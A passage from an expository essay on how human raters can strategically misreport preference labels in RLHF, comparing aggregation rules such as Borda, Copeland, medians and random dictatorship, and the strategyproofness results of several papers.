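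They also ran a small simulation with outputs numbered from 0 to 1. An output below 0.8 is worth its own number to everyone. An output at or above 0.8 is worth twice its number to half the raters and nothing to the other half, so its average value is still its number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks output 0.9 below output 0.5.

Their experiment with a real dataset is less conclusive. HH-RLHF contains some labels for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both isn't told which question the rater was answering. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data, so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which question applied. They then tested three reward models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher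 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness labels 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. This fits the theorem, but almost any way of averaging the two sets of labels would have given a result between the other two.

### Burying a rival

The blue-first raters in the colour example want to overturn red's win. They already label blue above both other colours, so they can't give it more wins, but they can take wins away from red by falsely labelling green above it. This is an example of burying, which means ranking a strong rival lower than you really prefer it to help a favourite.

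If one blue-first rater does this, red and blue tie on six wins. If two do it, two of the 15 labels are false, neither of them about blue, and blue wins 6 to 5 to 4. Blue's fitted score goes from 0.31 below red's to 0.27 above it.

The result depends only on how many raters, from either camp, label green above red. Blue's total stays at six as long as the blue-first raters keep ranking it first and the red-first raters keep ranking it last.

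| Raters who label green above red | Red | Blue | Green | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all sincere) | 7 | 6 | 2 | Red |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | Red and blue tie |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | Blue |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | Blue |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 | Blue and green tie |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 7 | Green |

Suppose all three blue-first raters bury red. Red can no longer win, and the red-first raters like blue least, so they have a reason to rank green first. If both report green, red, blue, green wins with seven. Voting theorists call this compromising, because the voter gives up on a favourite to block something worse. The reward model now scores green highest, although all five raters prefer red to green.

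This outcome is not stable. Green is the blue-first raters' last choice, and any one of them can create a tie between green and blue by going back to an honest label. In theory, tied outputs have equal scores, but in practice small chance differences in training would probably separate them. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a model on preferences that left all three colours tied, it settled on one of them (green, in that run) and gave it every time. A tie is therefore something like a coin toss between blue and green, which a blue-first rater prefers to a certain green. If a second blue-first rater also goes back to honesty, blue wins outright. The green outcome would be stable only if green won every tie, because then no single rater could gain by changing their own labels.

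Blue's win is harder to overturn with two buriers, because neither red-first rater can do it alone. Together, they can force a tie between blue and green by labeling green above red. One of the buriers can respond by labeling honestly again, which restores blue's win. The red-first raters can then return to honest labels too, which produces a tie between red and blue and gives the remaining blue-first raters a reason to start burying again. If each camp acts as a block and keeps blue where it truly ranks it, at least one camp can always gain by changing its labels.

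The blue-first raters need a good idea of how everyone else is labelling to bury the rival successfully. Two or three false labels get them their favourite colour, but five get them the one they like least, and raters on most projects can't see one another's labels while they work. They would also have to recognise the rival when it came up. That is easy with colours but harder when the rival is, say, a tendency to give long answers that is spread over thousands of responses.

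### A model that answers by chance

The Borda theorem identifies the output with the highest score, and burying benefits a rater if the trained model then always produces that output. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* starts from the same first-order condition but derives a very different incentive, because it studies a model that chooses randomly between two answers to each question, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their scores.

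If there is only one question and 73 of 100 labels favour A, the fitted gap is 1 and the model picks A 73% of the time. A developer would get the same behaviour by drawing one of the 100 labels at random each time the question came up.

With many questions, the model usually can't match every percentage, but it can still match the averages that determine how well raters do. The paper describes each answer by a list of features, such as its length, and assumes that a rater's value for an answer is a weighted sum of its features. At the best fit, the average amount of each feature in the model's answers equals the average amount in the answers that raters picked. Each rater's expected benefit is a weighted sum of those averages. So every rater does as well, on average, as they would if the developer answered each question by drawing a rater at random, in proportion to the number of labels each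 supplied, and following that rater's choice.

In the colour example, if each colour has its own feature and the model must choose between two colours picked at random, the fitted scores lead it to choose red in 7/15 of cases, blue in 6/15 and green in 2/15, the same shares as for a randomly drawn rater. If one blue-first rater falsely labels green above red, the shares become 6/15, 6/15 and 3/15. The model picks blue no more often than before, and some of its red answers have turned green, which this rater likes less. The false label therefore leaves the rater worse off, whereas it brought blue level with red when only the top score counted.

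Raters can gain by exaggerating here too, so honest labelling is not quite their best policy. In the earlier example of two raters with opposite leanings, if the one who would sincerely pick A 73% of the time always picks it, the model picks A 63% of the time, up from 50%. The paper proves that however far a rater exaggerates, exaggerating a little more would bring a further small gain.

A rater gains by misreporting only on the labels that they would sincerely have given to the answer they like less. If raters already pick the answer they prefer every time, pooled training is strategyproof. Each label then adds a fixed amount to the chance that the answer it names is chosen, whatever the other raters do, so the honest label is always best. If the raters also contribute in the same proportions on every question, the rule is a random dictatorship, which some researchers propose using deliberately.

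I hesitate to call this kind of exaggeration dishonest, because a rater who always picks the response they think is better is doing what most projects would want. If the other 27% of labels were mistakes, "exaggerating" only means being more careful. It is a misreport in the mathematical sense because the 27% is treated as information about how strongly the rater feels, which helps a developer weigh a mild preference against a strong one.

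The paper also bounds how far a pooled model with slightly noisy raters can be from the strategyproof version. For each rater, the bound is proportional to e^−m, where m is the rater's smallest gap between the two answers on any question the model will face. A smallest gap of 3 reduces the bound to 5% of its value at a gap of zero. A gap of 0.1 on even one question leaves the bound at 90% of that value or more, which guarantees very little.

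### Why the two results differ

Label noise can't be the whole explanation, because the colour raters always follow their rankings and still benefit from burying when the model always gives the top-scored answer. A small change in scores can then change the answer completely, whereas in a model that samples its answers, the same change only shifts how often it gives each one.

The difference also matters to the students in the grant case. A chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring response would never mention the grant, while one that answered by chance would mention it in 20% of conversations. With the invented values above, mentioning it is worth +3.2 to the average student, so the second chatbot would provide +0.64 on average, a fifth of the value of always mentioning it.

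The random-rater result also requires users' questions to match those that raters labelled. Suppose a model is trained on all three colour pairs, but users only ask it to choose between red and blue. It picks red 58% of the time if the labels are sincere, and 43% of the time if two blue-first raters label green above red. In the matched case, burying red had a downside for these raters, because the model chose green over red more often. Here nobody asks about green, so that downside disappears. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* acknowledges that a developer may not know which questions users will ask.

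A model that treats value as a weighted sum of features can still represent complex preferences, because a developer can add features. For example, if a rater likes jokes only in short responses, the developer can add a feature for short responses with jokes. But if the model lacks a feature that raters care about, fitting won't match that feature's average, and the guarantee holds only approximately. The guarantee is exact if the developer keeps the model's internal description of responses fixed and trains only a final layer on top of it, but chatbot training often changes the internal description as well.

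The last assumption is that the model always chooses between two answers. But a chatbot asked for its favourite colour chooses among all three colours at once. A randomly drawn rater would answer blue 60% of the time, red 40% and green never. A model that picks each colour in proportion to e^score, the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options, would answer red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%.

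Real chatbots probably fall somewhere between that and always giving the top-scored answer. RLHF pushes a chatbot towards high-scoring responses, but a penalty for moving too far from its earlier version keeps it from always giving the same one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the result as a middle point between the original model and one that always gives the answer with the most wins. The model in their experiment ended up close to the latter, answering red nearly every time.

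In the intermediate case, the model picks each colour in proportion to e^score. If two blue-first raters bury red, the model answers blue 43% of the time instead of 38%, red 33% instead of 51%, and green 25% instead of 11%. The two raters get slightly more of their favourite colour but much more of green, their least favourite, so they benefit only if they value red less than about a quarter of the way up from green to blue. With a weaker penalty, the model would choose the top-scored colour more often, and burying would also benefit raters who like red more than that.

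## How the incentive to misreport changes with the rule

Burying works because pooled training adds up each response's wins over all the others. Other rules encourage different kinds of misreporting, and a few give raters no reason to misreport. The differences are easiest to see when raters give numerical scores instead of choosing between responses.

Suppose a project asks five raters how cautious a chatbot should be, from 0 (it answers anything) to 10 (it refuses at the slightest risk), and combines their answers into one setting. The raters' ideal scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The mean is 5.2 and the median, the middle score, is 5.

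### Means and medians

Under the mean, the rater who wants 6 can get it by reporting 10, because the other four scores add up to 20 and a mean of 6 needs a total of 30. Reporting 10 doesn't change the median, because 5 is still in the middle of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* applies to AI training a general test for comparing rules from the economists Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. A rater's menu is the set of results they could bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always gets each rater the result they like best on their menu.

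If four raters report 2, 4, 5 and 9, a fifth can move the mean anywhere from 4 (by reporting 0) to 6 (by reporting 10). If the fifth rater's true score is 6, reporting it honestly gives a mean of 5.2, while reporting 10 gives the 6 the rater wants. The median can only fall between 4 and 5, so an honest 6 already gives the closest available result, 5.

Dropping extreme scores makes things slightly worse here, even though it sounds like a safeguard against exaggeration. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, which gives 5 if everyone is honest. If the rater who wants 6 reports 10, the project discards the 10 and keeps the 9 it would otherwise have discarded, so the result is the average of 4, 5 and 9, which is 6.

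| Rule | Result if all are honest | Menu of the rater who wants 6 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2 | 4 to 6 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 5 | 3.67 to 6 | 9 or more |
| Median | 5 | 4 to 5 | 6 (honest) |

Trimming limits how far an extreme report can move the result. If the scale went up to 100 and the rater reported 100, the mean would rise to 24, while the trimmed mean would still be 6.

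Keeping only the three labels closest to one another, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference, can reward raters for understating their views. Suppose four raters give a pair −1, 0, +2 and +2, and the fifth strongly prefers response A, which is −3 on that scale. If the fifth rater reports −3, the three closest labels are 0, +2 and +2, and the dataset records B as slightly better. If the fifth rater reports −1 instead, the three closest are −1, −1 and 0, and the dataset records A as slightly better.

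Under the mean, any rater whose ideal differs from the result has a reason to exaggerate. In the caution example, the raters who want 2 and 4 would report 0, those who want 6 and 9 would report 10, and the one who wants 5 could report honestly. The mean of 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10 is 5, and no rater can bring it closer to their ideal by changing only their own report. This mean equals the honest median partly by coincidence. For ideals of 7, 8, 9, 9 and 10, the same reasoning gives a mean of 8, while the honest median is 9. These predictions apply to raters who know how the others lean and calculate accordingly.

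### When a median is safe

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each rater has one ideal point and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. The drop can be steeper on one side, so someone who wants a 6 may mind a 7 more than a 3.

Raters gain nothing by misreporting when the rule is to take the median score. Raters whose ideal is above the median can move it only by reporting a score below it, which pushes the result further from their ideal. The reverse holds for raters whose ideal is below the median, and the rater in the middle already has their ideal.

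When the number of raters is even and the project averages the middle two scores, a rater can still gain by misreporting. If the scores are 2, 4, 6 and 9, the result is 5, and the rater who wants 6 can get it by reporting 8. Always taking the lower of the middle two scores, or always the higher, removes this incentive.

Moulin also identified all the other strategyproof rules for this setting. A strategyproof rule that uses only the raters' ideal scores and treats all raters alike must take the median of those scores and any fixed scores the project adds. A developer who wanted to lean towards caution could add two scores of 10, which would move the result from 5 to 6 without giving any rater a reason to lie.

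If one rater's preferences have two peaks, the guarantee fails. Suppose the rater who wants 2 thinks a chatbot should either answer nearly everything or refuse predictably, and so prefers 6 to 5. If this rater honestly reports 2, the median is 5. If the rater reports 6 instead, the scores become 4, 5, 6, 6 and 9, and the median rises to 6.

### Several features at once

A chatbot's behaviour varies in many ways besides caution, so a developer could take the median of the raters' weights for each feature separately and train the chatbot on those medians. Under this rule, a rater can gain by misreporting if the available responses force a choice between features.

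Suppose three raters who weigh detail and warmth differently compare two responses. One response has 2 units of each, and the other has 3 units of detail and no warmth.

| Rater | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Value of the warm response | Value of the detailed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Cho | 10 | 6 | 32 | 30 |

The median weights are 5 for detail and 3 for warmth, so the warm response scores 16 and the detailed one 15. Ben and Cho get the response they prefer. If Ana claims a weight of 10 on detail, the median for detail becomes 10, and the detailed response wins 30 to 26.

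Ana's true weight on detail was already the median, so on a single scale she would have gained nothing by misreporting it. But she cares about getting a particular response rather than about the median weight itself, and raising the weight on detail is a way to get that response. Her preferences about the weight on detail are therefore not single-peaked around her true weight.

The lie would be useless if the chatbot could be as detailed and as warm as possible at once. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume something like this for their median-based training method. They require that the developer can change any feature without affecting another, so the achievable amounts of the features form a box. Only the sign of each median weight then matters, so a rater who likes detail can do no more than vote for it. Real chatbots probably don't meet this condition, since making an answer longer, for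 example, tends to make it less concise.

### Majority votes

Under majority voting on a single pair, a rater gains nothing by misreporting, even if they know the other labels. If the other raters are evenly split, the last rater's label decides the outcome, and an honest label selects the response that rater prefers. If the others aren't evenly split and the last label can't create a tie, it doesn't change the outcome.

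The same holds for many pairs if the chatbot's answer to each question depends only on the vote on that question. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves this for majority votes and for any other rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely. The proof assumes a rater's total benefit is the sum of the benefits from each question.

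A reward model turns the verdicts on all pairs into one set of scores, so the pairs are no longer decided separately. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and then fit the Bradley-Terry model to the winners. In the ideal case, where every pair is compared, this ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, known in voting theory as the Copeland rule. Under this rule, blue, the majority winner in the earlier colour example, comes first, so the blue-first raters no longer need to bury anything.

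But burying can still work under the Copeland rule. Suppose blue beats red, green and yellow; red beats green and yellow; and green beats yellow. Blue then has three wins and red has two. Blue beats yellow by three votes to two, and one of the three raters who chose blue likes red best. If that rater falsely labels yellow above blue, blue loses to yellow and drops to two wins, level with red. As under the Borda count, the false label is about a pair that doesn't include red.

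Under the Borda count, every label changes the totals by one win. Under the Copeland rule, a label matters only if the pairwise contest is close enough for one vote to decide it, so a single rater in a large pool can rarely affect the result.

### The impossibility theorems

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no choice of rule removes the incentive to misreport in general. Allan Gibbard published a proof in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. The theorem covers rules that accept any ranking of the options from each voter and always name one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, then one voter is a dictator, meaning that the winner is always the option this voter ranks highest among those that can win, whatever the others submit.

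Relaxing any one of these conditions can remove the incentive to misreport. Raters gain nothing by misreporting under majority voting on a pair, because there are only two options, or under the median on a line, because single-peaked preferences exclude some rankings. In the caution example, no single-peaked rater could rank 5 below both 2 and 6, because 5 lies between them.

Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance, assuming that voters compare lotteries by their average value. A strategyproof rule must then be a lottery over rules that each either depend on a single voter's ranking or choose between only two fixed options. Gibbard called the second kind duples. If the rule must also pick any option that every voter ranks first, only random dictatorship is left.

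Chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance, so a theorem about RLHF generally needs the version with lotteries. The original theorem is enough only for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

Both versions also assume that raters could hold any ranking, but common models of RLHF rule some rankings out. For example, if a rater's value for a response is a weight times its length, the rater must like either the longest or the shortest response best. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* points out that such restrictions allow strategyproof rules that the classical theorems exclude, including majority voting on each question separately. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the restriction in their proof by giving every response its own feature, which makes all rankings possible.

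### Two methods that raters can manipulate

Kleine Buening and colleagues examined two training methods that other researchers designed for raters with conflicting preferences. Neither method pools the labels. One estimates each rater's weights separately, adds them up and trains the model to maximise the total, using cautious estimates where labels are scarce. The manipulation proofs assume unlimited labels, which makes every estimate exact.

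In their first example, Rater 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and Rater 2 cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Response A has half a unit of each feature, and response B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Rater 1 then claims to have the weights (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
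| True value to rater 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True value to rater 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Value that rater 1 claims | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total with the false claim | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The false claim makes B the winner. Rater 1's benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and total welfare falls from 1 to 3/4.

Rater 1 can't submit weights directly and has to make the claim through labels. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a truthful rater 1 would pick B over A about 56% of the time, because B is worth a quarter of a point more. The false weights imply 68%, but any rate above 62% would tip the total towards B, because rater 2 honestly picks A 62% of the time. Rater 1 therefore only has to exaggerate a real preference modestly.

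The second method, MaxMin-RLHF, aims to maximise the welfare of the worst-off rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the same two responses and the same rater 1 but give rater 2 the weights (1/2, 1/2). Response A is then worth 1/2 to both raters, and B is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and 3/8 to rater 2. The worst-off rater does better under A, so honest labels lead to A. If rater 1 again claims (1, −1), A appears to be worth nothing to rater 1 and the method switches to B, even though rater 1 is not truly worse off than rater 2 under either response.

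Total welfare rises here, from 1 to 9/8, so the lie is harmful only by the method's own standard. Any method that gives extra weight to whoever claims to be suffering probably has this weakness. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* derives some methods that set a welfare floor for each person and raise the weight of anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Under these methods, raters would have a reason to claim they are close to the floor.

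### How one rater can ruin the result

A single liar can do much more damage than in the two-rater example, as Kleine Buening and colleagues show. I illustrate their construction here with invented numbers. Four raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.25, and a fifth cares only about rhyme. Response A has only 9.999 units of accuracy, so its true total value is 9.999. Response B has 0.1 units of rhyme and 9.9995 units of exclamation marks, which no rater cares about, so its true total value is 0.1.

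If everyone is honest, A wins easily. The fifth rater gets nothing from A and would get 0.1 from B, so this rater reports a weight of 1 on exclamation marks and 0 on rhyme. B now appears to be worth 9.9995, slightly more than A, so B wins. The fifth rater gains 0.1, and the other four lose all the value they would have gotten from A.

The model limits the size of weights and features (here, to 1 for a rater's weights and 10 for a response's features), and the false claim is as large as those limits allow. Each honest rater's weight is only a quarter of the maximum, so one liar can match all four. If the honest raters put the maximum weight on accuracy, A would be worth about 40, and no claim by the fifth rater could exceed 10. The result is a warning about methods that accept much stronger claims than most honest raters make, not evidence that one rater can ruin any project.

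The misreport also depends on a feature that no rater cares about. Because the honest raters are indifferent to it, their labels don't offset the fifth rater's false ones. A developer could drop such features but would first need to identify them, and the fifth rater's labels make this one look very important.

### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that a strategyproof method, meaning one that never rewards lying, may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total welfare when there are k raters. That is 20% with five raters and 1% with 100.

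For a model that doesn't use chance, the proof turns a strategyproof training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If the method could choose between only two responses, it would do terribly whenever all the raters preferred a third. So at least three responses must be able to win, and by the theorem one rater must be a dictator, whose preferences alone decide the winner. Suppose the dictator values response X at 1 and response Y at 0.99, while the other four raters value Y at 1 and X at almost nothing. The method picks X, which has a total value of about 1, although Y's total is 4.99.

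Using chance doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose each of the five raters has a private favourite that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all five value a shared second choice at 0.99. Picking the shared response would total 4.95. Random dictatorship never picks it, because it is nobody's favourite, and totals about 1. If a method picked the shared response for its high total, any rater could gain by claiming to hate it.

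The proof has a small gap for methods that use chance. Kleine Buening and colleagues state Gibbard's theorem with dictatorships in place of rules that depend on a single voter, which are a broader class. A rule that flips a coin between one rater's first and second choices is strategyproof but not a dictatorship, and in the example above it would pick the shared response half the time. The bound still appears to hold with a harder example, in which each rater has a long list of private favourites worth nearly 1 and ranks the shared response below all of them. A strategyproof rule that depends on a single rater and treats all responses alike can't give a lower-ranked response a better chance than a higher-ranked one, so the chance of picking the shared response falls towards zero as the lists get longer.

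Random dictatorship reaches the 1/k bound if every rater's favourite is worth 1 and no response is worth less than 0. Each rater then has at least a 1/k chance of getting their favourite, so the expected total is at least 1, and the best possible total is k. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that if some raters have far more at stake than others, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best welfare. This can happen when a large majority has a weak preference and a few people have a very strong opposite one, as in the college-grant example.

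### What "worst case" leaves open

In their NeurIPS abstract, Kleine Buening and colleagues write that a strategyproof method must do k times worse "in the worst case". A preprint version of the abstract omits those words, so the claim sounds as if it applies to every project.

The worst case is the least favourable set of preferences raters could have. If all raters have the same favourite, random dictatorship picks it and loses nothing. Between these extremes, the loss depends on how much the raters disagree and about what. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* estimated this loss on four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. The researchers fitted each person's preferences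 to a short list of features (15 for the chatbot responses, from 2,387 people), so the estimates ignore any disagreement that those features don't capture.

The bound also applies only to methods that never reward lying. A method that allows small gains from lying can do much better, and the median-based method of Kleine Buening and colleagues allows such gains. Its welfare guarantee also relies on the assumption that the developer can adjust each feature independently.

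The bound doesn't compare how strategyproof and manipulable methods perform in practice. If all the raters are honest, adding up their preferences gives the best total, and using random dictatorship instead would lower it. Whether the switch is justified depends on how many raters would lie and how skilfully, which a worst-case proof can't establish.

### Averaging the moral views of a majority and a minority

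Strategic reporting can also change who benefits under a rule without changing how well the rule does in total. The clearest analysis of this concerns self-driving cars. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used about 18 million choices made by 1.3 million people on Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a car with failed brakes should hit. The paper's system estimates each person's weights on features such as the number and ages of the victims, combines everyone's weights into a single model, and uses that model to choose when a car faces a dilemma.

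Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked what averaging the weights would do to a minority. Their model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. A group's weights form an arrow, and only its direction matters, because doubling all the weights wouldn't change any decision. The groups disagree in proportion to the angle between their arrows, so they disagree on a third of dilemmas at 60° (60 out of 180) and on all of them at 180°.

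Even when everyone reports honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed dilemmas than its share of the raters. The average arrow lies between the two groups' arrows, but closer to the majority's than a proportional split would put it, and the gap grows with the angle between the groups' arrows. The table gives the shares for a minority of 30%, calculated from the model of Feffer and colleagues.

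| Angle between the groups | Both honest | Only the minority lies | Both lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% | 84.6% | 0% |
| 60° | 28.3% | 42.3% | 0% |
| 90° | 25.8% | 28.2% | 0% |
| 150° | 12.5% | 16.9% | 0% |

If only the minority lies, it reports an arrow that points further from the majority's than its real one does. When the two groups' true arrows are 60° apart, this moves the average from 17° away from the majority's true direction to about 25°, and the minority wins 42% of the disputes. But the majority can always cancel the lie by reporting an arrow tilted about 25° to the other side, which makes the average point exactly where the majority wants.

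The minority can't recover from this. If it went back to reporting honestly while the majority was still misreporting, the average would move even further from the minority's view. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed dilemma whenever neither group could do better by changing only its own reports.

Stable reports don't always exist. With a minority of 30%, there are none if the groups are about 155° or more apart. With a minority of 45%, that threshold falls to about 125°. In those cases at least one group always has a reason to change its report, so the model doesn't predict a fixed outcome.

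Feffer and colleagues treat each group as a single player, but they argue informally that its members don't need to coordinate. Members want the same thing, so each would choose the same lie if they knew the direction of the average and the group sizes. The incentive to lie seems weaker in practice than in the model, since one person among 1.3 million barely moves the average. The results apply better to organised groups or to projects with a handful of raters on each side.

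The model also assumes that people report their weights directly and that every direction of difference between two outcomes is equally likely. If people gave labels instead, a group would have to shift its answers across many dilemmas to produce the weights it wanted.

Taking the median of each weight would remove the incentive to lie in this model. But with only two kinds of rater, the median is always the majority's weight, so the majority would win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another way to extend the median is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Feffer and colleagues cite a proof that it isn't strategyproof in general.

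Random dictatorship does better on both counts. No rater gains by misreporting, and a 30% minority gets its way in 30% of the disputed dilemmas on average, whatever the angle. Feffer and colleagues also report the standard objections that it leaves too much to chance and is poorly suited to momentous decisions. For example, a car using it would decide whom to hit from the views of one website visitor, drawn at random from 1.3 million.

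## Rules and payments meant to make honest labelling the best choice

A project can encourage honest labels by combining them in a way that gives raters little to gain from false ones, or by tying payments to the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the first approach with a training method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. Here, an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that makes one rater's labels most probable.

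### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

The method again treats a rater's value for a response as a weighted sum of features, and it has four steps.

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to each rater's labels separately, which gives an estimate of how much that rater values each feature.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate. The result is a confidence set, which contains all the weights reasonably consistent with that rater's labels. More labels make it narrower, and so do pairs that differ a lot on the feature in question.
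3. Take the median weight on each feature across raters. Each rater's true weights could lie anywhere in their confidence set, so this step produces a range of possible medians.
4. For every way the chatbot could behave, find the lowest value it would have under any of those medians. Train the chatbot whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose a developer can set a chatbot's warmth anywhere from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. Three raters have estimated weights on warmth of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.6, each with a margin of error of 0.3. The median weight then lies between 0.1 and 0.7, so extra warmth is good even in the worst case, and the method sets warmth to 1. If the margin were 0.5, the median weight could be anything from −0.1 to 0.9. Extra warmth might then do harm, so the method leaves warmth at 0.

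Raters can gain by misreporting under this method only because the developer has to estimate their weights from noisy labels. Suppose one rater's weight on warmth is 2, another's is −2 and a third's is 0.1, and each labels 100 pairs that differ by one unit of warmth. The third rater's 95% margin of error is about 0.4, so honest labels leave it unclear whether this rater likes warmth. The method therefore keeps warmth at 0, and the rater gains nothing. If the rater instead labels as though the weight were 1, the estimated range becomes roughly 0.6 to 1.4, so the method raises warmth to 1 and the rater gains 0.1.

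With 10,000 labels each, the margin shrinks to 0.04 and honest labels produce the same result as the lie. Raters with weights below 0.04 might still exaggerate, but they would gain less than 0.04.

### How much a lie can gain and how much welfare the method loses

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a general bound that behaves like this example. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gain from lying ≤ constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

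Here n is the number of labels per rater, d the number of features and k the number of raters. Quadrupling the labels per rater halves the bound. The number of raters hardly matters because it enters only through a logarithm. The factor κ measures how badly a rater's pairs cover the features. It is large if the two responses in each pair barely differ on a feature that the chatbot could change. Guarantees for ordinary training usually require good data only about the best chatbot, but this one requires good data about every chatbot that a false report could lead to.

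The constant can be large. The underlying estimate, in the preprint's appendix, includes the factor 2 + e^x + e^−x, where x is the largest value a response could have to a rater. The factor is about 4 if x is close to 0 and about 150 if x is 5. Raters who feel strongly pick the same side nearly every time, so their labels give little information about exactly how strongly they feel.

A second bound covers the average welfare that raters lose compared with the best possible chatbot:

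lost welfare ≤ constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The coverage figure κ* reflects only how well the data covers the best chatbot, for the rater whose data covers it worst. The first term is the loss from using a median instead of an average, which shrinks as raters join. The second is the loss from estimating weights from limited labels, which grows with the number of raters. Going from 10 raters to 100 cuts the first term by about two thirds, ignoring logarithms, but raises the second tenfold unless each rater also gives 100 times as many labels.

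Few projects collect that many labels. In the Community Alignment dataset, the 2,387 people with at least 20 comparisons gave about 57 each. With 15 features, the second term would exceed 1,200 even before it is multiplied by the constant and the coverage figure, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. The actual loss could still be small, because the bound is only an upper limit.

The first term has a different problem. It depends on a lemma in the preprint that the median of many raters' weights comes close to their average. That is true if the weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but it can fail otherwise. In the college-grant example, the median value of the information stays at −1 and the average at +3.2 however many students the company asks, so the method would always suppress the information. The preprint's claim that the method converges to the best chatbot therefore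 needs a further assumption, such as symmetry.

Both bounds also depend on how the project collects labels. The developer must know the features in advance and be able to adjust each one independently (the box condition). The project must know which rater gave each label, and a person with two accounts would count twice in the median. It must also choose the pairs, which rules out datasets such as PRISM, where raters write their own prompts and so partly control the coverage of their data.

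The case for the method is theoretical so far. There are no experiments in the preprint's main text, and no mention of any in the NeurIPS abstract by Kleine Buening and colleagues.

### Voting question by question

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proposes combining raters' choices on each question instead of their weights on each feature. The developer works out which of two answers each rater would choose, ignores how strongly they would prefer it, and applies a fixed voting rule. The rule can differ between questions, for example requiring 90% support before a chatbot gives risky medical advice but only a bare majority on matters of tone. It can also pick answers at random in proportion to their votes, so that a 60–40 split leads to the more popular answer 60% of the time.

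The paper's proof about separate majority votes also covers these rules, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to be chosen and a unanimous vote settles the question. Under these conditions, raters gain nothing by misreporting. Exaggerating doesn't help either, because the rules ignore how strongly raters prefer an answer.

Raters can't vote on every question a chatbot will face, so the developer has to predict most votes from each rater's estimated weights. The proof assumes that these weights are exactly what the rater reported. With a limited number of labels, the developer may misjudge which answer a nearly indifferent rater prefers, and that rater again has a small reason to exaggerate.

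Raters can also gain by misreporting as a group, even when none could gain alone. Suppose three raters vote separately on whether a chatbot should use humour, cite sources and add warnings. Each rater values a different one of these at 5 and each of the other two at −1. If all three vote honestly, each proposal fails two to one. If the raters who like humour and sources agree to support each other's proposal, both pass. Those two raters then get 4 each instead of 0, and the third gets −2. The agreement requires trust, because either partner would get 5 by breaking it while the other kept it.

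### Building a lottery into one model

Random dictatorship uses a lottery to pick one rater, and the chatbot follows that rater's labels. It is the version of question-by-question voting in which each answer's chance of being chosen equals its share of the vote. The developer can give raters equal or unequal chances of being picked. A rater's labels matter only if the lottery picks that rater, who then wants the chatbot to follow their real preferences.

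Taken literally, this would mean training a separate model, or at least a separate add-on, for each rater and picking one at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that a single model can give every rater the same expected benefit as this lottery. The developer first works out how each rater's ideal model would answer the questions users will ask, and averages the features of those answers. The developer then averages the results across raters, in proportion to their chances in the lottery, and looks for weights that give one model the same average features when it chooses answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The questions determine these weights uniquely.

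Suppose two of three raters always prefer the longer response and the third always prefers the shorter. Users ask two questions equally often. The longer response is longer by one unit on the first question and by two units on the second. If the lottery is equally likely to pick each rater, it gives the longer response 67% of the time on both questions. A single model with a weight of 0.42 on length gives it 60% of the time on the first question and 70% on the second. Under both methods, answers average one unit longer than the shorter response, so each rater does equally well under either.

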